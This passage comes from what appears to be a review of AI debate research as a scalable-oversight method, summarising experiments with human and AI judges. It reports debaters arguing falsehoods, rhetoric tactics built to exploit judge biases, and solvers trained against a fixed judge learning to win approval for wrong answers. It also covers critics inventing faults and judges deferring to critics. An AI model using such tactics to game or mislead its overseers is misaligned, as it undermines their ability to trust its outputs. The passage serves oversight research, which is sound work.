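In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story, many people hold strong views. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people whose beliefs matched the scientific mainstream and 34 sceptics. Each judge said whether a claim was true or false, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The models worked from reference sources and cited them.

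The claims were narrower than the beliefs that divided the two groups. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. A person can be sure that masks work and still get this wrong, which may be why the groups started with similar accuracy. Before the debates, mainstream judges got 64.2% of the claims right and sceptics got 62.0%.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points, to 71.1% and 69.0% respectively. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%.

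Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by only 4.7 among sceptics, so Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helps mainstream judges most. But debate benefited both groups equally. They differed in how they did with a consultant, and even that difference is uncertain, because a test of whether belief changed the advantage of debate was inconclusive (*p* = 0.13).

The consultancies also show how far a lone adviser could sway judges. When we combine the subgroups that Rahman and colleagues report, judges ended up with the correct answer 84% of the time when the consultant defended it, and 37% of the time when he defended the wrong one. Of the judges who started out wrong and heard a consultant argue for the truth, 75% switched to the correct answer. Of those who started out right and heard a consultant argue for the falsehood, 51% gave up their correct answer.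 The truth was therefore easier to argue for than a falsehood, even with no opposing debater.

### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and recruited people who knew little about the topic they were judging. For each topic, the researchers also wrote a general true belief and a general false one. One false belief is that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A person who holds it will probably also accept the false statement that the United States spent the 1970s studying supersonic passenger flight and then concluded that it wasn't viable. The true statement in that pair is that the country banned such flights over its territory and so restricted an existing market.

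The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The experiment had 507 participants across five conditions, and roughly half in each condition held the false general belief. Each participant judged one debate or consultancy and answered the question before and after it. Participants had agreed not to look anything up, and the debaters had no passage to quote from. Any gain in accuracy therefore had to come from the debaters' arguments and unverified claims, together with what the judge already knew.

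Among the 92 people who judged a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant change. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. However, the groups started about ten points apart, and a group with more wrong answers has more to correct. The first 8.7 points of the debate group's gain only brought it to 50%, the level of guessing. Its final score was 53 right out of 92, and random guessing would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

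Two other conditions provide some further evidence that reading a debate helps. Their 232 participants also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one condition and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither rise was significant on its own. Across all 324 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. If their verdicts were independent, coin flips would reach 58.6% only about once in a thousand tries. The benefit looks real, but closer to ten percentage points than to sixteen.

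The judges' earlier beliefs still influenced their answers after the debate. In the group of 92, the accuracy of those who held the true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. The accuracy of those who held the false one rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so more than half of them were still wrong after hearing a debater defend the truth.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they learned from a debate. A group of 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. For example, someone who learned from the debate about American policy that supersonic airliners were already in service should find it easier to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The test is useful because a judge who merely followed the better speaker on the first question has not been told how to answer the second.

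Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards, which was not significantly better than chance. Because the second figure almost equals the 57.6% in the ordinary debate condition, Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the true difference between the two conditions could plausibly be as much as 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the benefit might carry over fully or not at all.

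### Verdicts corrected and verdicts lost

Judges' average accuracy can rise because they correct mistakes or because they keep answers that were already right. Both experiments recorded judges' answers before and after the debate, so the two effects can be measured separately.

| Experiment and condition | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
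| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Judges of debates abandoned fewer correct answers than judges of consultancies, but they did not correct more of their mistakes. In the COVID-19 experiment, most of the reduction in abandoned answers was among mainstream judges, who abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of all debates and 22.9% of all consultancies.

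The most likely reason is that a judge who starts with the correct answer always hears someone defend it in a debate, but in half of all consultancies hears only the case against it. The opponent is therefore useful as a safeguard against a bad adviser, and less useful when the adviser is usually right. This explanation also fits the worry that consultancy is too easy a baseline to beat, since most of the losses came from the experimenters' decision to have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

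In these debates, judges were about three times as likely to switch away from a wrong answer as from a right one. Some of that gap would appear even if debates were useless, because judges who know the answer keep it, while judges who are guessing may guess again. But guessing again would not change average accuracy, and average accuracy rose. So the side arguing for the truth had an advantage in these debates, even though each judge also heard someone defend the falsehood.

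### Rhetoric and speaking order

Liu and colleagues found little evidence of that advantage in their experiment. For each of four detective stories with known solutions, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused the innocent character whom readers had most often suspected. Both debaters worked from the same facts, and each gave three speeches. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

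The researchers made 68 debates. Four were plain, and in the other 64 one side argued using a tactic meant to exploit a known bias in human judgement. The researchers assigned these tactics equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect, so their use was unrelated to which side was right. On average, a tactic moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a plausible range from 2.9 to 14.2. Each of the four tactics seemed to help by 7 to 11 points, though none of the four effects was statistically significant on its own.

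The figure applies to rhetoric that the researchers had selected for its effect. They tried each treated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model shifted towards the treated side and none shifted away. Ordinary speech would probably sway judges less. But training against a judge's verdicts also selects for whatever sways the judge, over far more attempts.

A minority of judges could tell which side had used the rhetoric. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges, but they were no more accurate. The true side used the rhetoric in half the debates, so judges who marked a speaker down for using it would often have penalized the side that was right.

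Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. Earlier work had suggested the opposite, that the second speaker has the advantage.

This comparison can't separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories. The debater accusing the real culprit spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest. If the two stories in which the real culprit's accuser spoke first were easier, judges would have done better on them in any order. Running every debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with theirs, would remove this problem.

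Judges named the culprit about 52% of the time across all debates and 51% of the time in the plain debates, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. Unaided judges might have done even worse, since the innocent suspects were chosen to look guilty, but nobody judged the cases without a debate. These debaters could not offer quotations that a program had marked as genuine. In the experiments where debaters could, judges reached 84% and 88%.

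Liu and colleagues also sorted 242 written explanations by the kind of evidence the judge had relied on most. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), and the rest were right 46% of the time. The difference was largest for a story in which a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a party. One guest wears sharp heels that leave dents in thick carpet, and another, a colonel, has noticeably large pockets. Of the judges who relied on the physical clues, 85% named the woman in heels, compared with 25% of the others, many of whom thought the colonel had a better opportunity.

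This doesn't support a general rule. All but three of the 56 judges who cited physical evidence were judging the two easiest stories. In the easiest, about a missing quarterback, judges who cited it did worse than those who didn't (63% versus 76%). The heel marks helped because they identified the thief.

### How the judges reached their verdicts

The footbridge judge could reach a correct verdict by seeing the flaw herself, by relying on the procedure, or by following the better speaker. These experiments provide some evidence of all three.

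The clearest signs that judges saw the point for themselves come from experiments where they had evidence to inspect. Extracts helped the judges who had 90 seconds with a story, and heel marks helped those who noticed what they implied. The judges' mistakes are also what we would expect if they depended on seeing the evidence. Khan and colleagues read the debates that their human judges got wrong and found that the most common fault was a weak case from the debater defending the truth, usually because he had chosen poor quotations. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had left out important evidence in 46% of the debates their judges got wrong, and that the judge had overlooked a clear argument he did make in 38%.

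When there is nothing to quote, a reader's memory may play a similar part. In one of the debates about supersonic flight, the debater defending the truth mentioned that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. A reader who remembers Concorde can check that claim and see what is wrong with the reply that the United States could not ban something that didn't exist. A reader who has never heard of it has only the debater's word for the date.

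The evidence that judges relied on the procedure is more indirect. It is mainly that debaters persuaded judges of the truth with less quotation than consultants used. Judges could have good reason to trust the procedure in some experiments but not in others. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every debate, so the judges could learn how often an unanswered claim turned out to be true. Carro and colleagues' participants judged only one debate each, so they could not learn this. Some judges also ended the debate too early for the procedure to work. In a quarter of the wrongly judged debates that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

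The rhetoric experiment is the most direct evidence that judges favor the better speaker, because the researchers changed how one side spoke and the verdicts changed with it. By contrast, Michael and colleagues attributed only 8% of their judges' mistakes in debates to rhetoric and style. That figure could easily be too low, because it covers only wrong verdicts and leaves out judges who followed an impressive speaker to the right answer.

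The accuracy figures in these studies do not distinguish lucky verdicts from the rest, and asking the judges is of limited help.

A better test would reverse the rhetoric experiment by keeping the style of the speeches fixed and changing the facts. Suppose judges hear two versions of the footbridge debate, identical except that the rated load is 40 tonnes in one and 80 in the other. A crowd weighs 60 tonnes, so the correct verdict changes from "unsafe" to "safe". Judges will change their verdict if they do the multiplication, but not if they follow the more confident engineer.

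The tasks were also easier than those for which people would need debate. Most involved a short story or a single factual claim, and someone already knew the answer. Michael and colleagues note that their judges were predicting which answer the question's author had marked as correct, so knowing how such authors think helped. Carro and colleagues used statements that were simple in structure and hard only because the subjects were unfamiliar. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a scientific question that depends on a large literature, or for model knowledge that cannot be traced to any text.

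The judges also did not face the best possible dishonest debaters. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters may have a winning strategy that the students never found, in which case part of the 84% came from the liars' mistakes. The models in the later experiments had been trained to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues caution that the results might not extend to models that try to deceive.

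## Experiments with AI judges

Training a debater takes more verdicts than people could give, so the judge will often be another AI model. Such a judge need not have experiences to know an answer, since on the reliabilist account knowledge depends on reliably sorting right answers from wrong ones. How the judge sorts them also matters, because a model may work through a debater's claim or merely repeat it. The footbridge judges differed in the same way, as one did the multiplication and the other followed the better speaker. Experimenters can detect this difference more easily when the judge is a program, because they can run it on the same answer with a critic, without one, or with a critic who is wrong.

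### Mixed results in 2024

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with other methods on nine sets of questions, using about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat a judge that answered alone when the questions were about an article that only the debaters could read, though it did no better than giving the judge the article. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped a little or not at all. Debate seems to have helped judges more by giving them facts they lacked than by giving them reasoning they could not have done themselves. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that the judges had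 little practice at weighing arguments, because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly.

Another test let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Judges agreed with it about as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Their agreement was therefore no evidence that an answer was true, and training on their verdicts would reinforce the consultant's mistakes as well as its correct answers. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges did slightly worse when the first debater was right, but they were much better at rejecting its answer when it was wrong.

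### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, examines when debate helps a judge that can already see everything. A model proposes an answer to a problem, and a weaker model judges whether it is right. In debate, a critic from the same model as the proposer reads the answer, decides whether it agrees, and argues for that view. In consultancy, the proposer defends its answer unopposed. This consultancy is a fairer comparison than the usual one because the experimenters don't assign anyone an answer to defend. The tasks, all of which a program could mark, were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid.

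Accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts everything, so the paper uses a score called macro-F1. Take one verdict, such as "correct". Let TP be the number of times the judge gives that verdict and is right, FP the number of times it gives it and is wrong, and FN the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Then

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN),

and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 60.8% of the proposed answers are right, a judge that accepts them all is 60.8% accurate. But its F1 is 0.76 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

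The table shows how much debate changed this score, in hundredths. It also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the question for itself, according to a review of the transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
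| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairings and had no measurable effect on the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. Their original prompt had urged the judge to be sceptical, so it rejected too many good answers in consultancy, which made debate look better by comparison.

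Where debate helped, it did so mostly by reducing how often the judge accepted wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. This is the more useful of the two corrections for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. Models have to be better at checking answers than at finding them, and the critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. All five pairings met the first condition. Debaters solved 60% to 74% of problems but classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly. The two pairings that gained nothing failed the second condition, because the judge could already classify answers about as well as the critic.

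The judge also has to check the criticism rather than just summarise it. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of the reviewed verdicts after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate. The critic seems to have replaced the judge's own checking instead of guiding it.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, so both conditions might simply reflect capability.

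### A check that worked and one that did not

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe two transcripts that illustrate the difference. In the first, a program has to build a tree of *n* points that branch out from a single root. Each point has a subtree, which consists of the point and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees must add up to a given total, *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. This occurs when every other point is attached directly to the root, because the root's subtree then has *n* points and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has one. The proposed program, however, treated a request as impossible only if *s* was less than *n*.

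Without a critic, the judge traced the problem's sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and suggested trying *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program allows this request, but no tree with three points has a sum below 5. The judge derived the minimum again, worked through the example and rejected the program. It needed the critic to tell it where to look, but could then confirm the error without relying on the critic's word.

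In the second transcript, a program gave the wrong output for the input 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge made a table of checks that included this input, but wrote there that the program had a special rule for 0, which it did not. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence. Anyone who read only the table would have thought that the judge had verified the point. A written record of checks is useful to an auditor who repeats them, but it is poor evidence that the judge did them correctly.

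### Checking or deferring

A June 2026 revision of *When does debate help a weak judge?* added competition mathematics and examined what happens when the critic is wrong. It measured the judge's recall, the share of relevant cases that the judge identifies. Recall was lower when the critic was wrong than when it was right, falling from 87.5% to 46.6% for the larger Qwen pairing, from 77.5% to 52.2% for the smaller one, and from 90.3% to 56.4% for gpt-oss. Elasky and colleagues now think much of the benefit comes from the critic's skill at classifying answers, and that the judge is probably "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion.

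A judge that only copied the critic would have a recall of 100% in the first situation and 0% in the second, so these judges did more than copy. Some of the fall in recall would occur even if the judge did not defer to the critic, because questions the critic gets wrong are likely to be hard for the judge too. Measuring how much harm a mistaken critic does would require running the same judge on the same questions without the critic.

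Still, the figures weaken the case that the judges verified what they accepted. The larger Qwen judge did its own checking in 98% of the reviewed verdicts, but it was often wrong when its critic was wrong. It may have checked whatever the critic pointed to without being able to tell a good objection from a bad one. The judge and critic in every pairing also came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots.

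One commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because judges score higher when they divide their verdicts more evenly. Suppose half the answers are right and two judges guess at random. A judge that guesses "correct" half the time has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one that guesses "correct" nine times out of ten has 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect explains only about one point of the larger Qwen pairing's gain on code. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 percentage points for that pairing and by about 11 for each of the two logic pairings.

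The choice of comparison makes a larger difference. The revised post also gives scores for a judge that saw the proposed answer but no speeches. Debate beat this judge by 15 to 19 points in the three pairings that had gained from debate in the original paper, so the critic did help there. On mathematics, however, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with no speeches, 0.682 after a consultancy and 0.746 after a debate, so the critic only undid the harm the consultant had done by misleading the judge.

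Mathematics caused another difficulty because the models sometimes reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. Elasky and colleagues call this laundering reasoning. A critic could then expose a real mistake in the working of a correct answer. Because the judge had to rule only on the final answer, it could correctly find the step false and still give the wrong verdict.

Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the answer and the first criticism agreed with judges who saw the full exchange 94% to 99% of the time. This seems to conflict with the 2018 proposal, which relied on replies to show which alleged flaws were real. But these critics, unlike advocates assigned to a side, were free to agree with the answer, so the fact that one objected was itself some evidence against it.

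Letting a judge check a few facts can make it less accurate. In an informal experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented continents, and the judge could put yes-or-no questions about the facts to a third copy that had the full description. The dishonest debater won 1.9% of the 318 debates when the judge could ask nothing, 8.8% when it could ask one question, and 5.3% when it could ask five. In a smaller set of 39 debates with 20 questions each, the dishonest debater never won. A smaller judge also did worse with a few questions than with none. Sometimes the judge worded a question badly and got a misleading "no" about a claim that was essentially true. At other times it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of the argument.

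### Judges that start with an answer

The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments answered each question before they read a debate about it. The questions came from the same 100 pairs of statements about science and technology that the human participants had judged. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance (*p* = 0.068), while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4% (*p* = 0.044). Two Gemini models and GPT-4o did not change significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would have scored by guessing.

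The paper contrasts these results with the improvement among its human judges, but the larger models had less room to improve. A judge that starts with 85 right answers out of 100 can correct at most 15 mistakes but could change as many as 85 correct answers to wrong ones. The human judges started at 41.3% accuracy. The comparison would be fairer on questions that people and models initially found equally hard.

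Carro and colleagues also told some judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. After the debates, the Claude Sonnet 4 judges with the true belief rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, and those with the false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Each group moved further towards the belief it started with, perhaps because every debate supplied arguments for both sides. A lone consultant had the opposite effect, lowering the judges with the true belief from 92% to 75% and raising those with the false belief from 11% to 21%.

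Other models responded differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2% with the false belief, so a debate could sometimes overcome the instruction but usually didn't. It is hard to say how much this reveals about belief. A model told to think that supersonic airliners never existed may reject good evidence because it is following instructions, rather than because it finds the evidence weak.

Panels of judges did not solve the problem. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion about three times as often as judges in the majority (25.1% against 8.2%). Judges who alone held the correct answer abandoned it more often than judges who alone held the wrong answer switched to the correct one. In panels of different models, the reverse was true, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

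Debaters may also start with an opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that the usual experiments treat lying as defending a wrong answer, though a liar must also believe the answer is wrong. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated each other, sometimes defending their stated view and sometimes opposing it. All four persuaded the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, more often when they defended their own view.

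This result could mean that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it may also have arisen because the judge and the debaters picked up similar opinions in training, so that a debater defending its own view was often arguing for the side the judge already favored. In the debates with simultaneous speeches, the judge picked the same side of a given question in 84.5% of its rulings, regardless of which models were debating and which side each had taken. When GPT-5 compared single arguments without seeing the debates, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment could not measure the judge's accuracy. Any advantage from sincerity would help a debater just as much when its view was mistaken.

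### Advisers who are allowed to agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose removing the competition between debaters. Two advisers who disagree look for the crux, the point their disagreement depends on, and after each exchange either may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns. The judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

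The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of two advisers had started with the right answer. Two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges. On average they were right 19.6% of the time alone, 49.2% after a debate and 62.1% after a collaborative discussion. The debate figure is about what a judge would get by choosing between the two advisers at random. When the judges only read the advisers' separate arguments, without any discussion, they were right 57.0% of the time.

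The gain is large, but little of it comes from the judge. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on theirs. The more accurate adviser in each pair was initially right on about 64.6% of these questions, so a judge that knew which adviser was better and always chose its initial answer would have done slightly better than 62.1%. Jiang and colleagues accept that their method depends far more on the advisers than on the judge. They also assume that the advisers are honest, and they call cases where both settle on the wrong answer an agreement trap.

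A verdict of this kind is clearly open to the charge of knowledge laundering. The record would show that two advisers examined their disagreement and a judge approved the result, but the approval almost never depended on anything the judge had worked out. The verdict might still be reliable, but a user would have to learn that from the advisers' track record. Debate also left room for stronger judges to contribute. When the researchers tried more capable judges with one of the two pairs of advisers, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

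### Training on the judge's verdicts

The experiments described so far used models that had not been trained to debate, but debate was originally proposed as a training method. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against each other to win, which earlier attempts had not shown. The debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about stories, so the study measured how accurately the judge chose between answers, not whether training improved a model's own answers.

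The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues measured both. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. It saw only the solution in the one-player baseline, while in debate it also saw a criticism from a second copy of the solver. A comparison run rewarded the solver directly for correct answers.

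Training against a fixed judge can raise the rate of approval while making approval less informative. Suppose a solver writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are right, and the judge accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. An accepted solution is then right 86% of the time. If the solver learns what the judge tends to accept, the judge might accept 69 of the 70 right solutions and 28 of the 30 wrong ones. The approval rate has risen from 70% to 97%, but an accepted solution is now right only 71% of the time, barely above the 70% for a solution picked at random.

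Kenton and colleagues track this loss with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. With TN for the number of wrong solutions that the judge rejects, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

In the example, it falls from 0.52 to 0.14.

Something similar happened in the baseline runs. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less informative. The solver had learned to present its work in ways that won the judge's approval whether or not the answer was right. The judge's written reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

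With a critic, the judge stayed informative for much longer and kept working through the solutions step by step. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training the baseline.

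For debate, the researchers set the learning rate a quarter as high and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Slower learning alone might delay some exploitation of the judge, but it would not obviously explain the higher peak. The statistics also treat several attempts at one problem as independent, which makes the two-point difference look more certain than it is.

### Critics who learn to win

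Debate worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer criticisms. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is the default result of debate training unless developers find a way to restrict the players.

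They contrast their findings with those of another team, which trained debaters on easier mathematics problems at about the same time. That team's solver also became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious criticisms, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The studies also differed in models, problems and training methods, so the word limit may not be the only reason for the different results. A developer who cares only about the solver's answers might tolerate a dishonest critic as long as those answers keep improving, but a judge who relies on the critic cannot.

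Training also made the critic's decision to object less informative. The critic's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because it was rewarded for objecting. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was free to agree, so an objection was itself a reason for doubt. When a critic objects to nearly everything, the judge has to assess the content of each objection.

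Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. The critic often made up faults, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply kept the verdicts more informative and brought the solver's accuracy close to its level with the standard judge. Replies had made no difference with the standard judge, or in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Replies seem to help when the judge can't see through a false objection on its own, which is the situation the 2018 proposal was designed for.

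Researchers also tested whether a critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones can get the judge to do the same. They trained the critic with the true answers, in one run to label solutions and in another to lead the judge to the correct verdict. It learned to label solutions well but learned to convince the judge only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its first opinion too rarely. Either way, a debater's ability to recognise the truth does not automatically pass to the judge, and a judge that receives only the critic's verdict, without its reasons, has to trust the critic.

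Of these experiments, the baseline runs come closest to measuring knowledge laundering. A developer with no answer key would have seen only the reward rising, as if the solver were improving, while more and more of the approved answers were wrong. Debate reduced this gap between approval and correctness on mathematics problems, where the researchers could use the answer key to confirm that their word limits were working. On a question without a key, such as whether a research plan is sound, a developer could see that the critic had stopped conceding but would need another way to tell whether it had run out of honest objections.

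## Cross-examination in proofs, experiments and courts

When a critic objects to almost everything, the judge needs a way to find out which objections are sound. Lawyers do this by asking questions. Debate researchers use the lawyers' term "cross-examination" for a procedure possible only with software, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. This differs from a judge putting her own questions to the debaters, and from a lawyer questioning the other side's witness in front of a jury. A mathematical proof supports questioning copies. The evidence on the other two practices comes from experiments and is much less encouraging.

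### Terms that change meaning under pressure

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about physics puzzles that they ran with human debaters at OpenAI in late 2019. In free-form debates, the debater defending the wrong answer could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with a question of his own. The researchers tried to stop this by making the debaters pick one disputed claim and spend the next round on it alone. But each argument could have at most 250 characters, which left little room to define terms, so a dishonest debater could decide later what he had meant.

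One puzzle concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the tub need not overflow, because the air no longer takes up room below the waterline. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more water, but they don't. No single reading makes both steps of the argument true, but when the honest debater attacked one step, his opponent switched to the reading that made it true.

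Asking the dishonest debater what he means doesn't help much, because he already knows which half of his argument is under attack and can tailor his answer to the attack. The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably in the space available. They expected the switch to be harder to explain with concepts less familiar than ice and water.

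### Asking a copy that has not heard the objection

If the debaters are AI models, Bob can question a copy of Alice taken just after she made her claim about the iceberg. The copy has read nothing after that point, so it can't know which half of the argument Bob plans to attack. He asks it whether the iceberg's displacement includes the air. If the copy says "ice alone", Bob attacks the step from greater displacement to an overflowing tub, and he quotes the copy if Alice later changes the meaning. If it says "ice and air", he attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If it gives different answers when asked again, he shows the judge the contradiction.

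Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a debater may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show. Suppose the copy says "ice alone" 90% of the time and "ice and air" 10% of the time. The chance of getting both answers at least once in ten attempts is about 65%. If the copy is equally likely to give either answer, the chance of getting both is 99.8%.

The same rule can hurt an honest debater. If an honest copy words its answer carelessly 5% of the time, ten attempts will include at least one careless answer about 40% of the time. A dishonest opponent can then show the judge only that answer. The judge would be harder to mislead if she saw all ten.

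This kind of questioning suits a judge who knows little physics, because she can see that "ice alone" and "ice and air" conflict without knowing what the water does. It also takes little of her time, since the debaters do the questioning outside the main exchange and show her only the answers that matter.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers devised substitutes. In one, the debaters rewind the debate after any surprising cross-examination answer and replay it with that answer fixed. In another, which the researchers had not tested, each side has two members. One of Alice's team waits outside and answers Bob's question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. Bob's partner then tries to tell the two teammates' answers apart, and a correct guess wins the debate. One reader pointed out that any team with less than an even chance of winning should demand this test at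 once, because a blind guess succeeds half the time.

Barnes and colleagues also worried about debaters who say nothing definite. Alice might respond to a question about whether a claim is true by saying that Bob has framed it wrongly. Bob can show the judge this reply if Alice relies on the claim later, but the researchers thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination. They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium. A debater wants to be unpredictable to her opponent but consistent with her own copies, and the opponent is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which partners must make the same move, all four players think alike, and nobody can signal in secret. The debaters' strategies might then keep changing throughout training.

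### Checking one line of a long record

In the dispute over a simulation with 1,024 steps, Alice had to state what the deck was doing at the midpoint. That works only if the judge can read a full description of the deck. If that would take a billion figures, Alice can give only a rough description, and she can adjust the missing details to suit whichever half Bob attacks. Copies of Alice prevent this, because Bob can ask a copy made before she knows which half he will choose for any single figure. Barnes and colleagues show that, for debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long.

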